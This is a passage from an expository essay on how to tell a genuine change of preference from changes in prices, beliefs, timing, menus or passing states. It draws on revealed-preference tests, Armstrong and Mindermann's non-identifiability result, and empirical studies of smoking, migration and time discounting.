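In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, Bradley (2009) replied that the assumptions needed to keep tastes fixed "may well be as ad hoc as the assumptions about taste changes" they replace. Euphoric capital is open to this charge because nobody observes it directly, and an economist can choose how fast it runs down to match an addict's record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the functions describing how households turn goods into commodities are very difficult to determine. Stigler and Becker had made much the same complaint about unstable tastes, calling them a convenient crutch. Both complaints are fair, because economists can adjust either an unobserved stock or an unobserved taste to fit whatever happened.

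Dietrich and List (2013), in *Where do preferences come from?*, criticise the more general strategy of describing options so finely that preferences over them never change, and attributing every apparent change to new information. This keeps the assumption about preferences simple but makes the model of the mind much more complicated, because people must then have beliefs and preferences about an enormous number of finely described options.

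The strategy must also obey the rules of rational learning, so evidence can count against it. Suppose that in March the listener is certain she will prefer metal by September, whatever she learns in the meantime. If only learning could change her preferences, she should already prefer metal for September, because the value she now places on a September song should be the probability-weighted average of the values she might place on it after learning. If she books folk for September anyway, learning alone can't explain the change she foresees. A defender could suppose that she values loyalty to folk, but that adds yet another feature to the options. Dietrich and List (2009), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, had already objected that explanations based on learning leave out changes that come from experience itself.

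Strohmaier and Messerli argue that if preferences are states of mind, they are realised in the nervous system, which heroin interferes with. So there is a known way the drug could change what someone fundamentally wants, and it would be surprising if it never did. They say the same of brain damage and sleep deprivation, and of healthy changes such as growing up and pregnancy. An economist who holds tastes fixed has to explain why none of these causes changes them.

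This is the best of the replies because it brings in evidence from outside the record of choices, but it still doesn't settle a particular case. Heroin could act on the brain by making each dose less effective, which is what a loss of euphoric capital would be. A user who takes more and enjoys it less might have acquired a stronger craving, or he might want the same pleasure as before and need more heroin to get it.

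The original claim survives only as advice, which Strohmaier and Messerli themselves accept. Before saying that someone's taste has changed, an observer should look for a change in prices, skills or social circumstances that would explain the same behaviour, and work out what else that explanation predicts. The stronger claim, that tastes do not change, gets little support from economists' ability to build models in which they don't.

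### Rewards and ways of choosing

Stigler and Becker assumed that people choose well, given their tastes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They consider AI systems that learn what people want by watching what they do. They model a person as two parts, a reward function and a planner. Her reward function, R, scores the actions open to her in each situation. Her planner, p, turns those rewards into behaviour, and includes all her biases and mistakes. The resulting policy specifies what she does in every situation. They suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching her for longer can't reveal anything new.

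Suppose the listener's policy is to play metal whenever she can choose between folk and metal. At least three pairs of planner and reward produce it:

| Planner | Reward for metal | Reward for folk | What she plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | metal |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | metal |
| Plays metal whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | metal |

The same construction works for any policy. If we assign a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, a planner that picks the highest reward will reproduce her behaviour. So will a planner that picks the lowest reward, if we reverse the rewards. A planner that ignores rewards can also reproduce her behaviour whatever the reward function is, so the policy alone puts no limit on what she might want.

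Nobody would seriously describe a friend as the second row does. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people routinely judge what others want, and that their judgements often match. They infer that people must share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that nobody could have learned these from behaviour alone. Asking the listener doesn't avoid the difficulty, because her answer is also behaviour. A planner perverse enough to make her play music she hates could also make her say that she loves it. An observer who believes her assumes that she is trying to tell the truth.

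### Why simplicity does not pick the right pair

An observer cannot exclude the odd pairs by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Running the planner on the reward yields the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. Given a program for the policy, a few more lines are enough to generate any of the three pairs above, so all three are about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

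Reversing the sign of the reward in the true pair and making the planner undo the reversal adds almost nothing to the program. The true pair and its opposite are about equally simple, so a preference for simplicity can't even distinguish what the listener wants from what she most wants to avoid.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, based on informal arguments, that the true pair is probably more complicated than the three odd ones, because it would have to include the exact size of her biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true planner would have to get such details right.

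The proved parts depend on a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Someone could design a language that gives the true pair the shortest program, but they would have to know the true pair first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem either.

### A reversal between two dates

By definition, reversing a planner has the same effect on behaviour as reversing the reward it works on. If all of the listener's choices reverse between March and September, either her rewards or her planner may have reversed while the other stayed the same. A more ordinary possibility is that she chose by sound in March but by September had got into the habit of playing whatever was at the top of the screen.

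Yet showing that her rewards changed takes a weaker assumption than showing what they are. Suppose she used the same planner in both months and faced the same situations. A planner given the same rewards produces the same policy, so if her policy differs, her rewards must differ too. The observer only has to assume that she hasn't changed how she chooses, not that she is rational. He still wouldn't know the direction of the change, because if she always plays what she likes least, her move to metal means she has come to dislike it.

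Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar comparison in an appendix on manipulation, by which they mean anything from a manipulative advert to coercive brain surgery. A person follows one policy when left alone and another when manipulated, and three explanations fit:

- Her rewards are different when she is manipulated, and she pursues them rationally.
- Her rewards are the same throughout, but the manipulation has taken over her behaviour.
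- The manipulation has taken over her behaviour and, by coincidence, makes her do what her different rewards favour.

They say that a system *overrides* someone's rewards when it leads her to behave in ways that score badly by those rewards. If she is still a folk fan who rates folk 6 and metal 4, she gets 2 less each time the system leads her to play metal instead of folk. But the observer has to decide what her rewards are before he can apply the definition, so it doesn't help him choose among the three explanations. The definition also lacks a natural baseline, so a system that merely failed to correct her existing mistakes would count as overriding her rewards too.

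### Assumptions that restore identification

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes that someone who knows both the planner and the policy can deduce the reward. This works only to the extent that different rewards lead to different behaviour. If the observer knew that the listener ignored her rewards altogether, he would learn nothing about them from what she played.

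Researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. The listener picked folk seven times out of ten in March, so on this assumption folk was worth ln(7/3), or about 0.85, more to her than metal. In September she picked it three times out of ten, which implies that it was worth about 0.85 less than metal and that her preference had reversed.

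But suppose the September screen listed metal first, and being listed first adds 1.7 to an option's value. The gap of 0.85 in favour of folk then becomes 0.85 in favour of metal, with no change of taste. The observer can separate these explanations by listing folk first in half of the September choices. If her taste is the same as in March, she should pick folk about 93% of the time when it comes first. If her taste has reversed and position has no effect, she should pick it 30% of the time wherever it is listed. This experiment also assumes that coming first helps folk and metal equally.

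Armstrong and Mindermann warn that inferences based on noisy rationality go wrong when people make systematic mistakes, and they describe some attempts to do better. Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. Other researchers have tried to learn the planner itself, by assuming that it is close to noisily rational or by training on examples. An observer could get such examples by asking the listener to find particular songs. He would then know what she was trying to do and could see how the screen misled her, though he would have to assume that she chooses the same way when picking for herself.

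Examining the chooser's internal workings may also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She calls with a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards in his hand could beat. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that his hand is weak. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is strong. Her rewards in the two cases are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, her code could show which calculation she had made, provided that the variables meant what their names suggested. Nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain, so an observer using neuroscience also has to make assumptions about what its signals represent.

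### Rival explanations of the listener's picks

Most observers will readily assume that the listener usually plays what she wants to hear, answers honestly when she has no reason to lie, and chooses in much the same way in both months. Under those assumptions, each rival to a change of taste makes predictions that could turn out false. An observation in the table counts only against a rival being the *whole* explanation, since several rivals could each explain part of the change. For example, the listener picked folk four fewer times in September, and new beliefs could account for one of the four and a new price for another.

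| Rival explanation | How it could work with her taste unchanged | What would count against it | Section with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed beliefs | She has heard that the metal albums are better recorded. | She still picks metal after hearing part of each song just before choosing, as she did in March. | Separating a change of taste from a change of belief |
| Changed prices or options | The service has started charging for folk or made it harder to find. | She still picks metal from the March menu on the March terms. | Ruling out changed prices and options |
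| Timing or a passing state | The September choices came while she was out running. | She still picks metal at the times and in the moods in which she used to pick folk. | Ruling out timing and passing states |
| Noise | She picks folk half the time in both months, and chance did the rest. | The difference persists over many more choices. | Ruling out noise and changed use of the rating scale |
| Changed use of a scale | She rates folk lower because she has become a harsher marker. (This affects her ratings but not her picks.) | Her ratings of other things she likes as much as ever have not fallen. | Ruling out noise and changed use of the rating scale |
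| Selection | She now plays her folk on records at home, so the service sees only the rest of her listening. | A full record of her listening, on and off the service, shows the same shift. | Telling whether a choice changed a preference or revealed it |
| Strategic behaviour | She plays metal to influence what the service recommends, or because her friends can see. | She still picks metal when she knows that the choice is private and won't affect her recommendations. | Testing whether a recommender or AI assistant changed its users' preferences |

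## Ruling out changed prices and options

If the music service starts charging more for folk, the listener may switch to metal even though her taste hasn't changed. Comparing her March and September purchases won't show whether her taste changed, because the new price also changed what she could afford. Economists can account for prices by testing whether one stable preference could have produced all of a person's purchases.

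Suppose that the service sells single tracks. In March a metal track costs $1 and a folk track $2, and in September the prices are the other way round. Here are two records that the listener might leave:

| | Prices (metal, folk) | She buys (metal, folk) | Cost | Cost of the other mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More of the dearer kind, March | $1, $2 | 2, 4 | $10 | $8 |
| More of the dearer kind, September | $2, $1 | 4, 2 | $10 | $8 |
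| More of the cheaper kind, March | $1, $2 | 4, 2 | $8 | $10 |
| More of the cheaper kind, September | $2, $1 | 2, 4 | $8 | $10 |

Suppose she buys more of the more expensive kind. In March she spent $10 on a mix that was mostly folk, when a mix that was mostly metal would have cost $8. She could have bought the metal mix and $2 of extra tracks, so she must have preferred the folk mix. In September she spent $10 on the metal mix when the folk mix would have cost $8, so by then she must have preferred the metal mix, and no stable preference fits both purchases.

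If she buys more of whichever kind is cheaper, her purchases also change, but each month the other month's mix would have cost $10, and she spent only $8. Neither purchase shows which mix she prefers, and a stable preference is consistent with both. For example, she may always want to maximize the number of metal tracks multiplied by the number of folk tracks. With $8 to spend, she buys 4 metal and 2 folk at March prices and 2 metal and 4 folk at September prices.

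### The general test

On occasion t, a person faces prices pₜ and buys the bundle of goods xₜ. At those prices, another bundle x would have cost pₜ·x. If x would have cost no more than xₜ (pₜ·x ≤ pₜ·xₜ), her purchase directly reveals that she likes xₜ at least as much as x. If x would have cost strictly less, her purchase reveals that she strictly prefers xₜ. Both inferences assume that she buys the best bundle she can afford, and the second also assumes that some small change to any bundle would make it better for her. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, explain that the test needs an assumption of this kind because any record of purchases would otherwise be consistent with the buyer being indifferent between all bundles.

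A preference can also be revealed indirectly, through a chain of purchases. Suppose the service sells jazz as well, and the listener makes three purchases:

| Month | Prices (folk, metal, jazz) | She buys (folk, metal, jazz) | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | $1, $2, $3 | A = 3, 1, 3 | $14 | $12 | $16 |
| May | $3, $1, $2 | B = 3, 3, 1 | $16 | $14 | $12 |
| June | $2, $3, $1 | C = 1, 3, 3 | $12 | $16 | $14 |

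No two of these purchases contradict each other, but the three together don't fit any one ranking, because they show her preferring A to B in April, B to C in May, and C to A in June. The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out every such cycle, however long. It requires that if a chain of purchases reveals that she likes xₛ at least as much as xₜ, then xₛ must not have cost strictly less than xₜ when she bought xₜ.

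A buyer with a stable preference who always takes the best bundle she can afford will obviously satisfy GARP. The economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. If a record satisfies GARP, then some continuous utility function, on which more of anything is better, makes every purchase the best affordable one. The theorem also gives a way to check a record. GARP holds exactly when there are numbers uₜ, and positive numbers λₜ, such that for every pair of occasions

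uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ).

Here uₜ is the utility of what the listener bought at time t, and λₜ is the extra utility another dollar would have brought her. When she buys more of the more expensive kind, the inequalities require u(September) to be at least 2λ(March) lower than u(March), and u(March) to be at least 2λ(September) lower than u(September). Each purchase would have to be worse than the other, which is impossible. When she buys more of the cheaper kind, each utility may exceed the other by up to 2λ, so the inequalities hold if both purchases have the same utility. A computer can check a long record in the same way by linear programming.

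### What a failure shows

If the listener's record violates GARP, no single preference over metal and folk tracks can explain it without assuming she made mistakes. Her taste may have changed, but she may also have misread a price or chosen carelessly, or the record may leave out something that mattered to her, such as a friend's birthday.

The observer can narrow this down by testing each month separately. If her March purchases and her September purchases each satisfy GARP, but the two sets together violate it, then general carelessness is a poor explanation, provided she made enough purchases in each month for carelessness to have shown up. If she contradicts herself just as often within a single week of March, a contradiction between March and September is weak evidence that her taste has changed.

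The observer can also measure how severe the violation is. According to *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019), most studies of this kind use Afriat's efficiency index, also called the critical cost efficiency index. It relaxes the test by treating the buyer as if she had only a fraction e of what she spent. Her purchase of xₜ then counts as choosing xₜ over x only if x would have cost no more than e × pₜ·xₜ. The index is roughly the largest e at which the violations disappear (strictly, the least upper bound of such values). When the listener buys more of the more expensive kind, she spends $10 and passes over a mix that costs $8, so her index is 0.8. If the observer accepts that she may waste up to a fifth of her budget, he need not conclude that her taste changed.

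The index doesn't measure how much a taste has changed. Suppose she makes the same purchases, but metal is $1 and folk is $1.10 in March, and the prices are swapped in September. She now spends $6.40 each time and passes over a mix that costs $6.20, so her index rises to about 0.97, even though her preference between the two mixes reverses just as before.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the index can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if a passed-over bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Suppose every track costs $1 in March, and the listener buys 2 metal and 4 folk for $6. She could have bought 4 metal and 2 folk for the same amount. In September, when metal costs $2 and folk $1, she buys 4 metal and 2 folk for $10, although her March mix would have cost $8. These choices violate GARP, but lowering e even slightly below 1 removes the March comparison and therefore the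 violation, so the index is still 1. Services that charge one price for everything will produce many such ties, so the observer should report the result of the GARP test as well as the index.

### How a changed taste can pass

The listener who buys more of the cheaper kind passes the test, but her taste may still have changed. Perhaps in March she liked to hear exactly two metal tracks for every folk track, and by September she wanted two folk tracks for every metal one. With $8 to spend each time, she would have made the purchases in the table. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) states that if a record satisfies GARP and doesn't reveal, even indirectly, that someone likes bundle A at least as much as bundle B, then some preference that fits the record ranks B above A. So a pass shows only that a stable preference could have produced the purchases.

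A pass means more when it is harder to get. A common benchmark, which *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces to Gary Becker in 1962, is a consumer who picks at random from the bundles that use up her budget. Suppose the listener has $10 to spend each month and can buy fractions of a track. She violates GARP only if her March mix would have been cheaper in September and her September mix would have been cheaper in March. A random March mix has between 0 and 5 folk tracks, and it would have been cheaper in September if it has more than 3⅓, which happens a third of the time. The same is true of metal tracks in the September mix, so a random chooser passes eight times in nine.

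Selten's Area is the share of possible behaviour that passes the test, so a value near 1 means that the test rules out almost nothing. The Afriat Power Index applies to a record that has passed. It gives the smallest change in budgets that would create a violation, and a larger change means a weaker test. The listener who buys more of the cheaper kind spent $8 when the other mix cost $10, so the budgets would have to grow by just over 25% to create a violation.

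Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that adding goods eventually makes the test easier to pass, even though the buyer has more trade-offs to get right. For a fixed number of purchases, the share of behaviour that passes approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices stay within bounds and keep varying. To complete a cycle, and so fail the test, a buyer must at some point tilt her spending towards goods that were relatively cheap on another occasion. With many goods, few ways of dividing a budget are tilted enough, because most spread the money thinly over all the goods, just as most long runs of coin tosses contain about half heads.

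Crawford and Tian also ran simulations in which prices varied about as much as in the grocery purchases of 2,100 Denver households. With 10 purchases, over 95% of random behaviour passed the test once there were 11 goods. With 50 purchases, it took only 20 goods to reach that level. An experimenter can choose budgets that detect more random behaviour. At 20 goods, one established experimental design let 60% pass, compared with 99% under the grocery prices. But setting each new budget so that the previous purchase was only just affordable detected less. At 10 goods, 97% passed, compared with 77% under the grocery prices.

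An observer can also make the test stricter by sorting goods into groups and assuming that a person's preferences within a group don't depend on what she buys outside it. With 24 goods and 10 purchases, nearly any pattern of purchases passes. Sorting the goods into six groups of four cuts the share that passes to 7% or less. But a failure might then mean that the grouping was wrong, for example because the listener's ranking of folk and metal depends on how much beer she buys.

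Random choice is also an odd benchmark for studying changes of taste, because a listener whose taste has changed chooses well by one ranking in the first month and by another in the second. The observer would learn more by simulating the change he suspects, at the prices she actually faced, and counting how often the test detects it.

### The smallest change of taste that fits

Instead of asking only whether tastes changed, an economist can ask how much they would have to change to fit the record. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, give a buyer the utility function

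v(q) + αₜq₁,

where q is the bundle she buys and q₁ is the amount of one particular good in it. The function v stays the same throughout. The number αₜ raises or lowers the value of each extra unit of that good at time t, and it is the only part of her taste that can change.

In this model, a buyer whose taste for a good changes behaves as if her taste had stayed the same but the good's price had changed from p to p − αₜ/λₜ, which Adams and colleagues call its virtual price. Dividing αₜ by λₜ expresses the change of taste in money. A growing distaste for tobacco, for example, affects her purchases as a tax on it would.

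Suppose that only the taste for metal could change in the listener who bought more of the more expensive kind. Her September purchase then fits her March taste only if the folk mix cost more than the other mix at September's virtual prices. With a folk track at $1 and a virtual price of v for metal, 2v + 4 must be greater than 4v + 2, so v is below $1. She paid $2 for metal as if it cost less than $1, so her willingness to pay for another metal track has risen by more than $1. If only her taste for folk could change, the same calculation gives folk a virtual price above $2 in September, when it actually cost $1. This would mean she has come to value another folk track at least $1 less, which fits her purchases equally well.

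Adams and colleagues prove that a changing taste for one good can explain any record, as long as the person never buys the same amount of that good twice. If the good's virtual price is high enough on every occasion, a bundle with more of it always costs more. No purchase then reveals a preference for a bundle over another that contains more of the good, so no cycle can form. The method therefore can't test whether tobacco was the good for which tastes changed. The researchers assume that it was. Among the sets of αs that satisfy a version of Afriat's inequalities, they look for the one with the lowest sum of squares, so the actual change may have been larger.

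### Tobacco in Britain

Adams and colleagues applied this to Britain between 1980 and 2000, when the price of tobacco rose sharply relative to other goods. They used every second year of a household spending survey, partly to give habits time to weaken, and followed people who were 25 to 35 years old in 1980. They split this cohort into people who had left school by the minimum age of 15 and people who had stayed longer. Within each group, they ranked people by the share of their budget spent on tobacco, picked three points in the ranking, and called these light, moderate and heavy smokers.

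The survey interviewed different households each time, so to treat a place in the ranking as one person, the researchers had to assume that changes in price and taste never altered the order. A heavy smoker in 1980, for example, would still be among the heavy smokers in 2000. They call this assumption strong. Rising incomes also make GARP easy to satisfy, because new budgets may no longer cross old ones. To address this, the researchers estimated what each group would have bought if its budget had been just enough to buy its previous purchases at the new prices.

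At these adjusted budgets, tobacco's share of spending fell from about 10.7% to 9.4% among heavy smokers who left school early, and from about 7% to 2.5% among heavy smokers who stayed in school longer. Higher prices alone could not explain the fall in smoking in any group. Tastes moved further away from tobacco among the more educated, and the difference between the education groups was statistically significant for light and moderate smokers but not for heavy ones. In several years, the tastes of less educated heavy smokers did not differ significantly from their tastes at the start.

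Accounting for drinking makes the comparison by education less secure. Adams and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for light and heavy drinkers, excluding light smokers, and found a significant difference by education only among moderate smokers who drank little. They conclude that there was such a difference in every group except heavy smokers who drank heavily, which goes beyond these results. Among people who both smoked and drank heavily, tastes hardly changed at either level of education.

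"Taste" here means whatever changed people's willingness to pay after prices and budgets are accounted for, so it includes beliefs. Between 1984 and 1996, the share of people who said smoking causes heart disease rose from 45% to 83% among the more educated and from 40% to 72% among the less educated. Someone who smoked less because they came to believe this may have wanted both pleasure and a healthy heart all along. Adams and colleagues suggest that information and changing tastes were linked, but leave testing this to later work. Their evidence counts against prices as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that anyone's fundamental preferences changed.

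### People who move between states

Migration abruptly changes what is on offer to a person but not the person's past. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012) used it to separate the effects of the two. They combined records of American households' supermarket purchases with information about where the buyers had lived. Brands' market shares differ a good deal between states, so a coffee brand that leads in one may trail in another. The researchers compared people who had moved with lifelong residents of their old state and of their new one.

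About 60% of the gap between the two states closed as soon as people moved. The rest closed slowly, and half of it remained after more than twenty years. Suppose a brand has 60% of the market in the old state and 40% in the new one. On average, it would make up about 48% of a new arrival's purchases straight away, and still about 44% two decades later.

Bronnenberg and colleagues attribute the immediate part to supply, because the mover suddenly faces the prices, shelves and advertising of the new state and has had no time to form new tastes. They attribute the slow part to brand preferences, because she now shops in the same market as her neighbours but has a different past. On this interpretation, preferences formed by experience account for 40% of the geographical variation in market shares.

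The study makes a good case that something people bring with them when they move affects what they buy, but the division into supply and taste is less certain. Someone who already has a taste for life in California may be more likely to move there, in which case some of the immediate change would reflect a difference in taste that existed before the move. New neighbours might also change a person's tastes within weeks. The slow change could include beliefs, if a mover trusts the coffee she knows and has never tried the local one, and habits left by her earlier purchases. Residents of the same state may not face the same options either, because a mover may live near shops that cater for other people from her old state. Inferring a slow process from people who moved at different times also assumes that those who moved thirty years ago once resembled recent movers.

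Later studies of movers have found similar persistence elsewhere. In *The Caloric Costs of Culture* (2016), David Atkin found that people who migrate between Indian states keep their food preferences and get fewer calories per rupee than their neighbours, because the foods they favour can be expensive in their new homes. Supply cannot easily explain this difference, since the neighbours face the same prices. In *Food Deserts and the Causes of Nutritional Inequality* (2019), Hunt Allcott and colleagues found that American households that moved to places with healthier diets did not improve their own diets much.

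Amy Finkelstein, Matthew Gentzkow and Heidi Williams applied the method to medical care in *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care* (2016). They followed older Americans before and after a move, which controls for any lasting differences between people who move and people who don't. They attributed 40 to 50% of the regional variation in the use of care to patients and the rest to place. But the patients' share reflects their health as well as their preferences, so what movers bring with them may not be a preference.

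### Offering the same menu again

An observer who controls the options can avoid most of these assumptions with a fixed-menu test, which offers the same alternatives on the same terms at different times. The music service could show the listener its March menu again in September, with the same prices, screen order and button for playing nothing. It should also give her the same credit to spend each time.

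If she goes back to her March choices when the March menu returns, the September menu probably explains why she had been choosing differently. If she keeps choosing as she did from the September menu, the changed prices can't be the whole explanation. The service could have offered her the September menu in March, before her taste had time to change, to see how much of the difference was due to the menu, but it would have needed to know its September prices in advance.

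A different choice from the same menu doesn't by itself violate GARP, because the listener might be indifferent. Suppose she had $8 in March and bought 4 metal tracks at $1 each and 2 folk tracks at $2 each. In September she has the same budget and faces the same prices, but buys 2 metal and 3 folk. Both mixes cost $8, so she could rank them equally and have chosen between them arbitrarily each time. The observer can check this by offering her the March mix for a few cents less in September. If she were indifferent, she should take the discounted mix. If she still pays the full $8 for the new mix, she prefers it, and since she chose the old mix in March when both cost the same, the two purchases violate GARP and a stable preference no longer fits them.

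The terms must be the same for the listener, and the observer doesn't control all of them. A rival service may have started offering folk for free, which gives her less reason to spend her credit on it here. The March songs may have gone stale, so offering them again means offering her something different. The observer can use songs she has never heard, matched by style, but then he has to assume that the new folk songs are as good as the old ones. She may also remember what she chose in March and pick it again to seem consistent, which would hide a real change. Mixing the old menus unannounced among many others makes that less likely.

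## Ruling out timing and passing states

Even when the songs and prices stay the same, the listener may choose differently because the music will play sooner, or because she is tired, hungry or out for a run. Suppose she always picks folk at home and metal when running. If she made seven of her ten choices at home in March but only three of ten in September, her folk picks would fall from seven to three, even though she still wanted folk at home and metal on a run.

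### One apple or two

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who prefers one apple today to two apples tomorrow, but also prefers two apples in 51 days to one apple in 50 days. In both cases she would get a second apple by waiting one more day.

Economists usually assume exponential discounting, in which each day of delay reduces a thing's value by the same proportion. If something is worth v now, then after a delay of t days it is worth

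v / (1 + r)ᵗ

where r is the daily discount rate. In hyperbolic discounting, value falls steeply at first and then more slowly. A common formula is

v / (1 + kt)

where k sets how fast the value falls. Suppose that one apple is worth 1, two apples are worth 2, and r and k are both 1.5. (This is extreme impatience, but she has to be very impatient to give up a second apple to avoid a day's wait.)

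| | One today | Two tomorrow | One in 50 days | Two in 51 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 0.8 | 1.27 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.01 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 0.8 | 0.013 | 0.026 |

Exponential discounting can't produce her choices at any discount rate, because moving both options back by 50 days divides both values by the same number and leaves their ranking unchanged. With hyperbolic discounting, waiting one more day matters a lot when she could have an apple now, but hardly at all after a wait of 50 days.

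When day 50 arrives, she can have one apple at once or two the next day. The hyperbolic formula again gives values of 1 and 0.8, respectively, so she takes the single apple, although she had planned to wait. She still likes apples and discounts each length of delay as much as before.

Whether her preference has changed depends on how we describe the options. Her ranking of "one apple on day 50" and "two apples on day 51" has reversed, but her ranking of "one apple now" and "two apples in a day" has stayed the same. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a paper on how AI systems influence what people want, counts such reversals as preference change. That is accurate for the dated apples, but she has not become less patient, because on day 0 she would also have chosen one apple immediately over two the next day.

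If the observer asks both apple questions on the same day, he learns two parts of what she prefers that day but doesn't observe a change. The lecture slides *Time Preferences* report a similar pattern among thirsty people who could have some juice or wait five minutes longer for twice as much. When the smaller drink was available immediately, 60% chose it, but when it was 20 minutes away, only 30% did. This difference can arise without anyone's preferences changing.

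### Asking again on a later day

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes three properties of a person's preferences over dated payments:

- Stationarity: on any given day, her ranking of two payments doesn't change if both move further into the future by the same amount.
- Time invariance: her ranking depends on how long she would have to wait from the day she is choosing, whatever day that is.
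- Time consistency: her ranking of two payments with fixed dates stays the same as those dates approach.

Any two of these properties imply the third. Suppose someone's preferences are stationary and time invariant, and on day 0 she prefers two apples on day 51 to one on day 50. By stationarity, she also prefers two apples on day 1 to one on day 0. By time invariance, on day 50 she will prefer two apples the next day to one that day. So she still prefers two apples on day 51 to one on day 50, as time consistency requires.

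An observer can test all three with two questions on day 0 and one on day 50:

| Day 0: one today or two tomorrow? | Day 0: one on day 50 or two on day 51? | Day 50: one today or two tomorrow? | Stationary | Time invariant | Time consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | one | one | yes | yes | yes |
| one | two | one | no | yes | no |
| one | one | two | yes | no | no |
| one | two | two | no | no | yes |

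Comparing the two answers from day 0 tests stationarity. Comparing the "today or tomorrow" answers from day 0 and day 50 tests time invariance, and comparing the two answers about days 50 and 51 tests time consistency. The hyperbolic discounter answers one, two, one. Someone who answers one, one, two gives matching answers on day 0, but by day 50 she has become willing to wait. The observer can discover this change only by repeating the "today or tomorrow" question on a later day.

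A different answer on day 50 still doesn't prove she has become more patient. Halevy suggests that someone might refuse to wait at first because she doubts the experimenter will pay, and agree later because she has come to trust him. Her belief would then have changed, and her patience could be the same.

Halevy asked first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia such questions. Each student chose, on every line of a list, between $100 immediately and a sum from $99 to $110 a week later. The sum at which she switched to waiting measured her patience. She also completed a list for payments four and five weeks away, and four weeks later she chose again between immediate payment and a week's wait. In a second experiment, the gap was five weeks, and students didn't know beforehand that they would face the question again.

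| Properties the student's choices satisfied | First experiment (117 students) | Second experiment (59 students) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 35% | 37% |
| Only time invariance | 10% | 10% |
| Only stationarity | 21% | 20% |
| Only time consistency | 13% | 5% |
| None | 21% | 27% |

Few participants chose like hyperbolic discounters. In the first experiment, 12 students satisfied only time invariance, and 3 of them were more impatient about immediate payments than about distant ones. In the second experiment, 6 participants satisfied only time invariance, and 5 of them were more impatient about immediate payments.

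A shift between the two dates was much more common. In the first experiment, 64 of the 117 students switched at a different sum when they faced the same choice four weeks later. Excluding differences of $1, 50 did. Some of these differences may be measurement error. About a third of the 64 had taken every immediate payment on one of the two dates, and Halevy suggests that they may have been short of cash. A temporary need for money can make a student choose immediate payments without any lasting change in patience.

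### Patience and risk over longer periods

In *Constant Discounting, Temporal Instability, and Dynamic Inconsistency in Denmark*, Harrison, Lau and Yoo (2024) tested 413 Danish adults in autumn 2009 and 182 of them again between April and October 2010. Participants chose between sooner and later sums of money. They also chose between gambles, which helped the researchers separate impatience from the tendency to value extra money less as sums get larger. The researchers also corrected for the possibility that people who took part, or came back, differed from those who didn't.

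The estimated average discount rate fell from 10.9% a year in 2009 to 7.5% in 2010. Someone who values each krone equally would take 3,000 kroner now over 3,300 in a year at the 2009 rate, but would wait at the 2010 rate. In 2009, participants gave almost no special weight to immediate payments, so a one-day study would have given no reason to expect them to change their plans. Harrison and colleagues rejected both the hypothesis that discounting was stable and the hypothesis that choices were time consistent.

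The repeated test still doesn't show why the discount rate fell. *Dynamic Consistency in Denmark* points out that such tests have to allow for changes in people's circumstances between the two dates. Discounting may also vary over shorter periods, as Wiegand found by measuring the same people repeatedly in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*. So if someone is more patient in September than in March, an observer would need measurements from other months to know whether the difference is unusual for that person.

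Attitudes to risk raise a similar problem. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity of risk preference measures* (Alexandra Bagaïni and colleagues, 2025) combined data from over half a million people. People's reports of how willing they were to take risks were more stable over time than their choices in behavioural tasks such as gambles. But different measures agreed poorly with one another, so a stable score on one doesn't establish that a person's general attitude to risk is stable.

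### Hunger and other passing states

In *Out of Control*, Loewenstein (1996) calls states such as hunger, thirst, sexual desire, moods, pain and drug craving "visceral factors". They feel good or bad in themselves, and they change how attractive things are relative to one another. Loewenstein uses them to explain why people sometimes knowingly act against their own interests. In later work, Loewenstein and colleagues argued that people in one state find it hard to imagine what they will want in another. In one of their experiments, people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. Those who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than those who had already tried it and become curious.

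In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) studied both hunger and delay. They offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a free snack to be delivered in a week. The healthy snacks were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. Employees chose either just after lunch, when most would be full, or late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. They also knew which of these times the snack would arrive. A week later, the researchers returned and let everyone choose again.

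| Hunger when choosing in advance | Hunger when the snack arrived | Chose unhealthy in advance | Switched from healthy to unhealthy | Switched from unhealthy to healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hungry | hungry | 78% | 82% | 5% |
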